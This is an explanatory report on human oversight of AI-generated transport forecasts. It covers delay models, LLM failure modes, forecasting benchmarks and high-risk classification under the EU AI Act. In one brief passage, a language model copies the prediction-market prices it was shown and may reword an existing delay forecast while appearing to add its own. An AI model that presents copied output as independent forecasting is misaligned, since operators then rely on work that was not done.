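# Human oversight duties for transport operators who act on AI-generated forecasts

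## AI-generated forecasts in transport and the people who act on them

An AI-generated forecast is a statement about a future transport condition that comes wholly or partly from a machine-learning system, which is software that derives its rules from past data rather than from a programmer. The forecast may concern a train's arrival time, the flooding of an underpass, the failure of a wheel bearing or the number of passengers on a line not yet built. The output may be a number on a departure board or a paragraph from a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely continuations. Transport operators, the organisations that run services or manage infrastructure, use these forecasts to decide whether to hold a connection, close a line, order a part or build a station.

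In most of these cases, a person decides whether to act on the forecast, and safety rules, AI laws and courts place duties on that person or their employer. Human oversight is the usual term for the arrangements that let a competent person understand, question, override or stop the use of an AI output. The arrangements needed depend on the decision and on how the software produces its output.

### Operational and planning forecasts

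Operational forecasts, such as predictions of train delays, support decisions made within minutes to days. *Echtzeit oder Halluzination?* (2025), by the passenger association Berliner Fahrgastverband IGEB, describes the conventional method of predicting delays. Every stop on a train's route starts at "+0". If the train falls three minutes behind the timetable, the system changes all the remaining stops to "+3". Some systems make small corrections, for instance by assuming that a train can recover time during a long scheduled stop.

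In 2018, Germany's state-owned railway, Deutsche Bahn, introduced a machine-learning alternative to the older forecasting logic, which the company says keeps a "+5" delay at "+5" whatever lies ahead of the train. The machine-learning system finds patterns of delay in past journeys and combines them with live data. According to Deutsche Bahn (2026), it uses several million real-time data items and produces a new forecast every minute, which goes out to all passenger information channels.

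If a train's forecast arrival time is too early, a connecting bus may leave because nobody knew it had to wait. If the forecast is too late, the bus waits unnecessarily. A departure forecast that is too late brings passengers to the platform after their train has gone. A departure forecast that is too early does less harm, although some passengers will give up on a connection they could have caught.

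The passenger association also disputes how Deutsche Bahn scores its forecasts. The company counts a forecast as reliable if, 15 minutes ahead, it comes within three minutes of the actual time. Suppose 100 trains are due to leave, and 70 leave on time, 20 leave five minutes late and 10 leave much later. A conventional forecast of "+0" for all of them scores 70%. A machine-learning forecast of "+2" for all of them scores 90%, because both the punctual trains and those five minutes late fall within the tolerance. Yet a passenger who trusted "+2" to the minute would have missed 70 trains. These figures are invented and don't measure how often this happens, but the example shows that a forecast with a higher score can be less useful for a particular decision.

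Berliner Fahrgastverband IGEB would drop historical statistics and calculate delays only from known causes such as speed restrictions, single-track sections and the minimum gap between trains. The two approaches overlap, because Deutsche Bahn's development plan for 2024 to 2027 adds several of the same causes to the machine-learning system, including speed restrictions, occupied track and the order in which trains must run.

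Planning forecasts inform decisions that last for years, such as the size of a station or the capacity of a drain. After the extreme heat of summer 2022, Network Rail, which manages most of Britain's railway infrastructure, set up a task force on rising temperatures. The Met Office, the national weather service, advised it, using the UK Climate Projections to inform planning and resilience measures. The Met Office also supplies rail operators with operational forecasts of leaf fall, poor wheel grip and trees blown down by wind. It does not present the climate projections as AI-generated, but they illustrate how planning differs from operations. An operator learns within a day whether the rails were slippery, but may wait until decades after the track is laid to learn whether a temperature projection was right.

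### Three technical arrangements

Software can produce a forecast in several ways, and the sensible checks depend on the method. The simplest is a numerical forecasting model such as Deutsche Bahn's. Because its inputs and output are numbers, the operator can compare a long run of forecasts with what happened and confirm that the live data feeds are working.

Some numerical models contain a language model. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes ST-LLM, which adapts a language model to predict taxi and bicycle flows and produces no text. Its mean absolute error on taxi pick-ups was 5.29, against 5.43 for Graph WaveNet, a neural network built for this kind of data. Graph WaveNet did slightly better on root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. A system like ST-LLM needs the same check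 as any other numerical model, whatever the supplier calls it.

A language model can also produce the forecast itself. DelayPTC-LLM, another system in the survey, predicts whether metro passengers will wait or give up after they hear of a delay. It was right in 83% of past cases, against 53% for the general-purpose model GPT-4, but had a lower F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. An operator needs both figures, because a system can achieve high accuracy by mostly predicting the more common outcome. Li and colleagues point out that any explanation generated with the forecast also needs to be checked against the facts, and a fluent explanation is not evidence that the forecast is right.

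In Aviation International News' *AI in Business Aviation* (2026), Matt Liotta, chief business officer of the charter airline FlyExclusive, says that a person asked to complete the phrase "cleared for runway" without further information would decline to guess, but a language model will output a number. For tasks that have to be right every time, he advises having the AI call a deterministic tool, which always returns the same result for the same input, and use that result.

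That advice describes the remaining arrangement, in which a language model only queries or summarises a conventional model or database. TP-GPT lets traffic managers query a transport database in ordinary language. It answered 80% of 50 test tasks flawlessly, against 44% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. TransitGPT does the same for published timetables, and with worked examples and error feedback, GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 tasks rose from 74% to 90%. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these tests, so the scores are dated, but the same types of error can still occur. A query can run without an error message and still fetch the wrong data, and a correct figure can come from yesterday's data. For this kind of use, Li and colleagues list checks on location and time, numerical consistency and how recent the source is. In practice, the operator wants to see the query, the time stamp and the original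 number beside the summary.

Commercial products can make it unclear whether an output is based on a conventional calculation or comes from a language model alone. *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (Haynes, 2026) describes an assistant that drafts schedules, finds drivers for open shifts, displays live performance figures and suggests responses to disruption. A buyer would have to ask how each of these outputs is produced before relying on it.

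### Who handles a forecast

Job titles vary between countries and modes of transport, but the same few roles recur. A controller monitors the live network from a control centre and can often correct the forecast by hand. If a train has a door fault that will take ten minutes to fix, the controller adds ten minutes to the forecast, because the model could not have learned about that delay from past data.

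Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a group convened by the German transport ministry, found that faulty real-time forecasts, which show an implausible time or one already in the past, occur mainly where staff create them by hand. The group wants software to compare manual and automatic forecasts and, in pilot projects, to let the automatic forecast overwrite a manual entry that fails the comparison. The parties still have to define when this may happen, and a train company has to volunteer. Oversight usually means that a person can override a machine, but this proposal would let software override a person, and the group's finding about manual entries provides some evidence for doing so.

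A dispatcher decides which train goes first or, at a bus company or airline, which vehicle and crew take which trip. Richta (2025) presented a decision support tool for this work at DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company. Fixed rules first check and prepare the input data. An optimisation program then searches for the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops, with a target of under 60 seconds for mixed traffic and under 30 for suburban trains. Finally, the software translates the plan into recommendations, and the dispatcher decides whether to follow them. The plan is the best one only for the data used, so a dispatcher who knows of a fault missing from that data has good reason to depart from the plan.

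Planners work further ahead, on timetables, fleets and infrastructure. Managers decide whether the organisation uses a tool, which decisions to use it for, and who may overrule it. Suppliers build or maintain the tool and usually know more than the customer about its training data and limits. The T-Systems customer reference *Deutsche Bahn & T‑Systems* describes the supplier's part in developing the railway's forecasting engine and moving it to the cloud. Regulators check whether operators meet their obligations, and some also issue the permissions operators need to run.

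One organisation can hold more than one of these positions. Deutsche Bahn uses its own delay forecasts and also offers them to other train companies. Berliner Fahrgastverband IGEB objects that those companies give up control of their real-time data. It says they could trace every delay figure to its origin under the conventional method, but now numbers appear that their staff cannot explain. This matters for oversight because a controller who cannot trace a figure has little basis for disputing it.

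### Four sources of duty

A duty to check a forecast can come from a statute, a condition of a licence or safety certificate, official guidance or the general standard of reasonable care, and these sources differ in how binding they are.

German law directly obliges DB InfraGO to supply certain data to train companies, and the Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn report assigns the Federal Network Agency, the economic regulator, to check that it does. Statutory duties of this kind apply whether or not AI is involved, and the EU's AI Act adds others for systems in its high-risk categories.

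A transport operator that breaches the conditions of its licence or certificate can lose the right to operate. To get a safety certificate in the EU, for example, a train company must show that it has a safety management system, which is a set of documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. If a new forecasting tool changes how the company handles a risk, those procedures apply to the change even where no rule mentions AI.

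Official guidance sets out what an authority expects or recommends of those it addresses. The July 2026 AI policy of the US Department of Transportation (2026) makes the degree of oversight depend on the "frequency, persistence, and impact of use". Any organisation could apply this principle, but the policy governs the department's own use of AI, so it places no duty on a bus company that adopts the idea.

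The standard of reasonable care applies where no more specific rule does. In common-law countries, a court hearing a negligence claim asks what a reasonably careful operator would have done in the circumstances. Guidance and industry practice can serve as evidence of this, so ignoring even a non-binding document may count against an operator. Liotta has a blunter rule for anyone who pastes AI output into a message: "you better be ready to own it because it's yours". This is a working norm rather than a statement of law, but it is a prudent assumption for an employee.

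### How far use has gone

Li and colleagues graded 127 reports from January 2023 to August 2026 on language models in transport operations by how far anyone had tested the language-model component.

| Stage of evidence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Conceptual design | 3 |
| Working illustration without a quantitative test | 26 |
| Offline or simulated test against a defined reference | 97 |
| Bounded live pilot | 1 |
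| Documented, sustained routine operation | 0 |

In the survey's only live pilot, Traffic-R1 ran traffic signals at ten intersections for six weeks, alternating weekly with manual control. Experts approved the routine plans and supervised changes during incidents. The mean queue was 31.3 under the model and 34.5 under manual control, but the developers did not report the unit or match the weeks for traffic demand. Traffic-R1 chooses signal phases rather than forecasting traffic, so the survey contains no live trial of a language model as a forecaster.

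Transport operators and suppliers describe frequent use of AI-generated forecasts. Deutsche Bahn updates its delay forecasts every minute, and according to Tageblatt's *Bahn setzt auf KI für schnellere Infos bei Verspätungen* (2026), it has promised to use more AI to tell passengers about delays and platform changes sooner. FlyExclusive's tool combines company data with aviation, weather and aircraft-position feeds to project how the day will develop. It flags a late flight and the tight turnaround that will follow, and it can also show that the passenger is running late, in which case the delay does not matter. Henry Li, the head of Sacramento's transit district, calls AI a daily tool in *How SacRT Harnesses AI Technology Daily* (2026).

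The two sides count different things, which explains most of the gap. The survey covers only generative language models. Deutsche Bahn's system is a numerical model. Sacramento's daily AI consists of cameras on a hundred buses, which spot illegally parked cars and damaged stops, and drones that inspect track. Neither is a language model, and the cameras and drones detect present conditions rather than forecast future ones. Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor, who spoke on the same panel as Liotta, uses an older type of machine-learning model for go/no-go decisions and plain statistical regression for other tasks, "because it works consistently". The survey would not count any of these systems, however heavily the operators rely on them.

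The survey's scope accounts for more of the difference. It covers road transport and urban transit but not aviation, and it relied mainly on one academic index and English search terms. Operators seldom write about their tools in journals. Li and colleagues mention some practitioner examples, including an announcement system with a language model at the Swiss bus operator PostBus and a planned upgrade to the Chicago Transit Authority's chatbot, but they distinguish these descriptions from tested performance. Optibus announced its assistant in June 2026, ten weeks before the search closed, which was too late for a record of sustained service to exist. A launch announcement shows that a product is on sale, but not how many dispatchers use it or how often they are right to use it.

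The zero in the table therefore reflects only published evidence, and language models may well be in routine use that nobody has documented. An operator buying a numerical delay model can ask the supplier for years of forecasts and outcomes, but one buying a language model that makes forecasts will find no comparable public record and has to build one in a trial before staff depend on the output.

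## How AI-generated forecasts go wrong

An operator building its own record of a forecasting tool has to know which errors to look for. Some occur because the future is uncertain, and others come from old inputs, invented content, unfamiliar conditions or misplaced certainty. Most leave a trace in the output or in the record of past forecasts, but a reader can't always see it at the time.

### Plain inaccuracy

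A forecast can be inaccurate even when its inputs are current and the software works as designed. For example, a delay model may predict that a train will arrive eight minutes late, but it arrives twelve minutes late because an unusually large crowd boarded on the way. Operators can't detect this kind of error from the forecast itself. Only by comparing a long run of forecasts with outcomes can they learn how large the errors usually are and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Conventional traffic and ridership forecasts also have a long record of such errors.

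The mean absolute percentage error, one of several measures of forecast accuracy, averages the size of the errors as a percentage of the actual figures. If forecasts of 900 and 220 passengers are followed by actual counts of 1,000 and 200, each is 10% out and the mean is 10%. The measure doesn't show that the first forecast was too low and the second too high. It can also mislead when the actual figure is small. A forecast of three passengers for a night bus that carries one is 200% out, although nobody would run the service differently because of that error.

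Forecasts of events, such as flooding, often take the form of a probability. The Brier score measures these by counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an 80% forecast of flooding scores 0.04 if the underpass floods and 0.64 if it stays dry. The score can mislead when events are rare. If an underpass floods on one day in a hundred, a tool that forecasts 0% every day never warns anyone but still averages 0.01, which looks excellent. Forecasting the base rate of 1% every day takes no skill and scores slightly better, at 0.0099. For this reason, forecasters often report a skill score, the percentage by which a tool improves on a simpler or existing forecast.

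Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges a tool forecasts. If a tool gives 90% ranges for 200 arrivals and only 150 arrivals fall inside them, the coverage is 75% and the ranges are too narrow. A tool could also reach 90% coverage with ranges too wide to be useful, so width matters as well.

### Stale information

Stale information was once correct but no longer describes the situation a decision depends on. It can enter a forecast in at least four ways.

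The first source of error is a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, warn that a model working only from its training can give outdated answers. If a line opened after the cutoff, the model may describe the old network as current. Such an answer typically has no source or time stamp and mentions nothing recent.

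The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant text it finds, along with the user's question, to the language model, which writes the answer. This gets around the cutoff but makes the answer depend on the collection. If the collection still holds last winter's speed restrictions, the forecast will be wrong even if the model summarises them perfectly. An outdated document is in one way harder to spot than an outdated model, because the answer may come with a citation. The reader needs the document's date or version number, which not every system displays.

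A delayed sensor feed can make old readings look current. If a water gauge stops transmitting at 14:10 and the database keeps its last reading, a flood forecast made at 15:00 treats that reading as the present level. The signs are a value that stays the same for implausibly long, or a gap between the observation and forecast times. For this reason, Li and colleagues want the age of each observation to accompany the data. A forecast also ages while the software computes it. Li and colleagues cite VLMLight, an experimental signal controller that took 9.35 to 11.48 seconds to process a simulated scene, with a signal window of 13 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to check the result.

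An assistant that reads only the static timetable file will recommend the 17:42 on a day when the operator has cancelled it. Transit agencies publish their planned services in a standard format called GTFS, but delays and cancellations appear in a separate real-time feed. Checking the file's version won't help, because even the latest edition isn't meant to include today's disruption. Operators can spot the problem when every answer matches the published timetable to the minute, even during a storm. TransitGPT's test scores came from static files, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested the system on live tracking.

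A forecast based on up-to-date data can still give the wrong time if the software handles clocks badly. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) presents a test of language models on clock changes, time zones that differ by a fraction of an hour, and similar problems. It warns of serious errors if operators of critical infrastructure rely on a model during a clock change. When the clocks go back, an hour of the night occurs twice, so a forecast arrival time of 02:30 may be ambiguous or wrong by an hour.

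Small models can also recommend action after the time for it has passed. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) covers models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Some recommended action every time the window had already closed. Others seemed perfect, but their accuracy fell by 30 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the format of the prompt. Further training on 200 varied examples raised the accuracy of partly capable models by 12 to 37 percentage points. These results don't carry over to the largest current models, but small models are the natural candidates for roadside or on-board equipment.

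### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a language model. The model writes what is likely, so it can produce a train number or place name that looks right but doesn't exist. Li and colleagues distinguish statements that contradict the source from statements that no source supports. Both kinds read as smoothly as true statements. A reader can catch a contradiction by checking the source, but an unsupported statement takes longer to expose because the reader has to search for evidence and find none.

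Models can invent numbers as well as names. *ARFBench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about time series (measurements taken at successive moments) from software failures. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers. In 48% the model had misread the data, for instance by inventing values or time ranges, in 42% it had left some of the supplied data unused, and in 10% it had failed to follow instructions. The sample is small and comes from another industry, but a model that summarises bearing temperatures has much the same task. The omissions matter to a transport operator because an answer based on three sensors out of four may contain no false statement.

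Invented content can be added to a sound forecast, as happened at the US National Weather Service. In January 2026 its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast graphic for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. According to Mellen's *'Whata Bod'* in the Washington Post, the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", to the south, avoiding the stronger gusts. Neither town exists, and several other labels were misspelled or in the wrong place.

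The agency said that a local office had used AI to create the base map, the background for the forecast. It said the correction was quick, though Saturday's post stayed up until Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. John Sokich, a former employee, said that agency policy is to label experimental products and that the missing label was probably an oversight. In November another office had posted a forecast image with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, but the agency did not confirm that AI had produced it.

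The map was wrong, but Mellen reports no error in the wind forecast it was based on. Chris Gloninger, a meteorologist she interviewed, stressed that a bad graphic does not discredit the science behind AI weather models, which are an entirely different technology. A highway crew acting on the graphic still needs to know where the wind will blow, and a correct probability beside an invented place name doesn't tell them. The crew could have recovered the forecast from the original data, but not from the graphic.

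### Complete answers that are wrong

A finished route or incident report that meets most of the requirements is harder to fault than one containing an invented town, which is easy to notice on checking. *MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models plan routes that meet most of the requirements but not all. The researchers collected anonymised voice requests from users of Amap, a Chinese navigation service, and tested models that could call its mapping tools. The requests ranged from finding a petrol station to planning a drive that avoids tolls or passes through a named square. The researchers had recorded the map service's replies in advance, so every model worked with the same traffic and weather data.

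One evaluation measured how often AI models gave complete answers to 7,098 requests, and how often those answers met all the user's explicit and implicit requirements. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best final result, with an answer to 84.38% of requests and a valid final plan for 69.09%. About 15% of requests therefore ended in a finished plan that broke at least one requirement, which is nearly one in five of the plans delivered. These flawed plans do more harm than missing answers, because a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. Qwen3-235B delivered more answers (85.95%) but fewer valid plans (66.69%), so a buyer who compared only delivery rates would have chosen the worse of the two.

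Newer models may score higher on the same requests, but scores could fall in live conditions, because the frozen replies excluded outages and changing traffic and the researchers had removed ambiguous requests. Partial scores can be even more misleading. Li and colleagues describe a test of seven-day itineraries in which extra guidance raised GPT-4o's meal-planning score from 0.61 to 0.80, while the share of itineraries that met every requirement stayed at zero.

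Models that interpret traffic camera footage can miss events or get their timing wrong. *From Detection to Understanding* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 80 short clips from 17 public videos. The best overall, Cosmos3-Super, answered 89.8% of yes/no questions about events correctly, but the times it gave for incidents overlapped the true intervals by only 25.6% on average. Overlap is the time the two intervals share, divided by the total time they cover. For example, an answer of 12 to 16 seconds for an incident at 10 to 14 seconds scores 33%. These results may overstate Cosmos3-Super's ability, because its developers had trained it on the companion dataset.

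Zhang and colleagues examined another model, which they had trained for the task, and found 27 answers that missed the true time interval entirely, 16 of them by a second or less. A control room sending a recovery truck can ignore an error that small, but it matters to an investigator who needs to know which car moved first.

The same model failed to mention a crash in 9 of 49 scene descriptions that should have included one. In one example, a grey SUV turned and hit a black sedan, but the model described a black SUV travelling steadily in its lane. If a second tool used that description to forecast congestion, it would have no basis for predicting any. The text shows no sign of such an omission, so an operator can detect it only by checking the video or another source.

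A bias toward one answer is easier to detect. VAD-R1, a model built to analyse unusual events in video, answered "No" to 94% of the yes/no questions, although "Yes" was correct for half of them. Its accuracy was 51.3%, close to chance.

These tests mostly concern what has already happened, but *OmniTraffic* (2026) includes a small forecasting task in which a model sees two consecutive images of a junction and chooses the image that comes next. In the example it discusses, Gemini 3 Pro chose wrongly because it followed one conspicuous vehicle and missed the changes in the other lanes. One example can't establish how common the error is, but it shows that a model can identify the vehicles correctly and still predict the wrong next state.

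### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

Drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in a model's training data. A delay model trained on five years of operating data may become less accurate after a new timetable or a new type of train is introduced. Each forecast still looks normal, but the errors grow over months or jump on the date of the change. Unfamiliar conditions can also arise suddenly and pass within a day, as in a record heatwave. The operator then cannot watch for a gradual rise in errors, and needs to know in advance how the model performs in extreme conditions.

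Weather models provide the best recent evidence. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It tests whether each model predicted temperatures or winds beyond the 1979–2017 record for a given place and month, using forecasts for one to ten days ahead made at 708 starting times in 2022. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that the model failed to predict, and "false" is the share of predicted records that did not occur.

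| Model | Heat records missed | Heat predictions false | Wind records missed | Wind predictions false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

The AI models missed more records partly because of how developers train them. Developers commonly train models to minimise the squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C. The best forecast by this measure is 37°C, which is below the record despite the 50% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it predicts extremes more often and raises more false alarms.

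The ranking of the models therefore depends on the score used. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues counted only occasions when a record occurred, since that method ignores false alarms. The AI models did better at longer range on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. An operator deciding whether to inspect track for heat damage would probably want misses penalised more heavily, because a wasted inspection does less harm than a buckled rail. The researchers also found that the models carried roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, which is the match between forecasts and what then happens. An operator could therefore correct for a model that predicts extremes too mildly, for instance by sending out inspectors when its forecast comes within two degrees of the record.

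*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this reading. It compared forecasts by how much information they contained after recalibration, and on that measure GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast period in the study.

Models that produce probabilities avoid much of the problem. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They compared both with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than anything in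 the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

The physics ensemble did much better after a standard statistical correction, which many weather services apply before they issue a forecast. The share of records beyond its whole range fell to 9–16%, although its Brier score improved by only 14%. Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook a property of single-value forecasts for a weakness of AI. Their evidence is strong for heat, but it covers one year and does not extend to wind, which matters more to a railway concerned about falling trees. A buyer told that "AI is better at extremes" would need to ask which extremes, and whether the product supplies probabilities or a single figure.

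### Unfounded confidence

A forecast has unfounded confidence when it expresses more certainty than its record supports. This is easier to test when the forecast gives numerical probabilities, which can be compared with outcomes. In Wessel and colleagues' data, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected physics ensemble implied, and 0.72 times as often as forecast after statistical correction. The correction improved the forecasts overall but overshot for the rarest events, so good calibration on ordinary days does not guarantee it on the days that matter most.

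A language model can also express confidence in words. "The line will reopen by 16:00" sounds firmer than "the line may reopen by 16:00", but the difference may only be one of style unless the developer has tied the wording to a tested probability. Li and colleagues caution that confident wording and a plausible chain of reasoning can lead people to rely on a claim with weak factual support. If a tool's forecasts are worded just as confidently during major disruption as on quiet days, the wording may not reflect how likely they are to be right.

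Longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues had a video model that had not been trained for the task write out its reasoning before answering, its average score fell from 34.3% to 17.2%. After training, it scored about the same with or without the written reasoning. In route planning, however, Song and colleagues found that a reasoning mode improved every model they compared, by up to about six percentage points. Whether the extra text helps depends on the tool and the task, and readers can't tell from the text whether it has helped.

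### Back-tests that contain the answer

Operators and suppliers often judge a tool by a back-test, which runs it on past dates and compares its forecasts with what happened. This works for a numerical model if the developer keeps the test period out of the training data. Biegert and colleagues chose 2022 as their test period for that reason, and warn that scoring AI weather models against the data used to train them gives them an unfair advantage.

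The problem is harder to control with a language model, because its training text may include news reports, official inquiries and social media posts about the events in the test. A model asked to "forecast" how long a storm closed a main line two years ago may repeat the answer from a newspaper. Remembered answers like this raise the back-test score above the accuracy the operator will get in service. In a hypothetical example, a tool is right 95% of the time about events before its knowledge cutoff and 60% of the time about later ones. If four-fifths of the test cases come from before the cutoff, the tool will score 88% in the back-test but only 60% in service, where every case lies in the future.

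Removing later information from the inputs solves only part of this problem. *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models for Forecasting* (2025) used 2,777 accidents on San Francisco Bay Area freeways to predict their effect on traffic 15 and 30 minutes ahead. The researchers used only the police log entries written before the moment of prediction. But the accidents happened in 2017, well before today's language models were trained, so the training text could have included reports of them. It probably included little about a minor freeway collision, but it would have included a great deal about a bridge collapse or a famous storm.

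The cleanest solution is to test a tool on events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecaster submits a prediction, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that this rules out contamination from training. A transport operator can do the same by storing a tool's daily forecasts and scoring them later. This takes longer than a back-test, and a tool that forecasts rare floods may need years to collect enough cases to score.

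A model can also copy a forecast from its inputs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices its testers had shown it, where 1 is a perfect match. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the criticism, but the number came from the organisation that runs ForecastBench. In a control room, a language model that receives the existing delay forecast may just reword it. The operator has to score both forecasts and compare them to find out whether the model adds anything.

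### Language models against human forecasters

Language models have quickly become better at forecasting questions whose answers are not yet known, but in late 2024 and 2025 they clearly trailed the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the leading models' Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 a year later. The later score was still 0.017 behind that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that humans also led in 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI on questions from prediction markets.

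Superforecasters' lead over AI systems has since disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on market questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the change in questions.

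In a more direct contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the humans had won by about 20 points. The choice of system still made a large difference, because a team of all 274 AI entrants finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

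These results make it unreasonable to dismiss a forecast only because a language model produced it. They are weaker evidence about the quality of a particular transport tool, because the questions come from fields such as politics, economics and finance, and the leading entrants are specialised systems rather than chatbots alone. Cassi AI's system, which led the July ranking, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information, filters it for relevance and age, and combines the forecasts of several models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models about six months behind such systems.

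Alexander also considers it an open question how well the skill carries over to other types of forecast, including conditional ones, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Transport staff regularly need conditional forecasts, such as how late a branch-line train will run if it waits for the express. A good record of forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasts like these.

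### Knowing the failure modes of a particular tool

Awareness of known failure modes has to include specific knowledge of the tool, not just the knowledge that AI can make mistakes. A user would need to know what kind of software produces the forecast, which live data it receives, how old those data can be before the forecast becomes unreliable, and what the tool does when a data feed stops. If the tool uses a language model, the user would also need to know whether the model calculates the figure or only reports it, what its knowledge cutoff is, and which documents it can search.

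A forecasting tool's record of errors matters as much as its design. A maintenance planner should know how many failures the tool missed and how many of its alarms were false. Li and colleagues list other useful evidence, such as errors of location and direction, results from places and periods outside the training data, and the slowest response times as well as the average. The supplier may hold some of this evidence and the operator the rest. Only the operator is likely to know that a line has new trains this year or that a gauge at one bridge often fails.

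No single person needs to know every way a forecast can go wrong. The manager who buys a delay model should understand how the supplier tested it, while the controller on shift mainly needs to know which situations are missing from the model's data, such as a door fault that nobody has entered. A software update may fix one fault and introduce another, so a description of last year's version may be out of date.

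Staff using an assistant that draws only on the planned timetable mainly need to know that its answers do not account for today's cancellations. A station employee who has been told this will check the live feed before sending passengers to the 17:42. A colleague who has heard only a general warning about AI has no particular reason to doubt the assistant's answer, since the train is in the timetable and the time is correct.

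## When AI law requires human oversight of a forecast

A station manager can choose to warn staff that an assistant leaves out today's cancellations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, makes this kind of briefing compulsory for AI systems in its high-risk class. It also requires the organisation to assign a competent person to oversee the output of these systems. Most of the forecasts that transport operators use appear to fall outside the high-risk class.

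The Act covers forecasting software. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A machine-learning delay model fits this definition. The conventional method of adding three minutes to every remaining stop probably doesn't, because the software applies a rule that a programmer wrote rather than inferring one.

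The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. A bus company that buys a forecasting tool is a deployer, while a railway that builds one for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so a clause about operators isn't specifically about transport companies.

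### Safety components in road traffic

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers AI systems meant as safety components in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry does not include railways, airports or ports.

The most detailed reading of the entry is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reduces it to three conditions that must all hold: the system is a safety component, its use concerns the listed infrastructure, and the organisation using it is a "critical entity".

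Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The July amendment says a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. That definition covers a tool that warns of flooded underpasses, but not one that predicts missed connections.

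For infrastructure, the draft guidelines are narrower than the statute. They require the system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and exclude systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". Only six functions qualify, including detecting dangerous situations, detecting worn parts and triggering a safe stop. This leaves out the half of the definition that concerns dangerous failure. A road tool designed for efficiency, but whose errors could kill someone, would therefore not be covered under the draft, though it arguably would be under the statute. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

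The condition about critical entities comes from a separate EU directive, under which each member state identifies organisations that provide essential services. For road traffic, these are road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems. The same flood tool could therefore be high-risk at one road authority and not at its neighbour, even if both face the same flooding. A bus company would not normally meet this condition.

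A provider has to classify its system before selling it, but it may not know which customers are critical entities, because the designation can be confidential. Under the draft, a designated buyer can demand a compliant system in its procurement documents without revealing why.

### Purpose, combinations and staff forecasts

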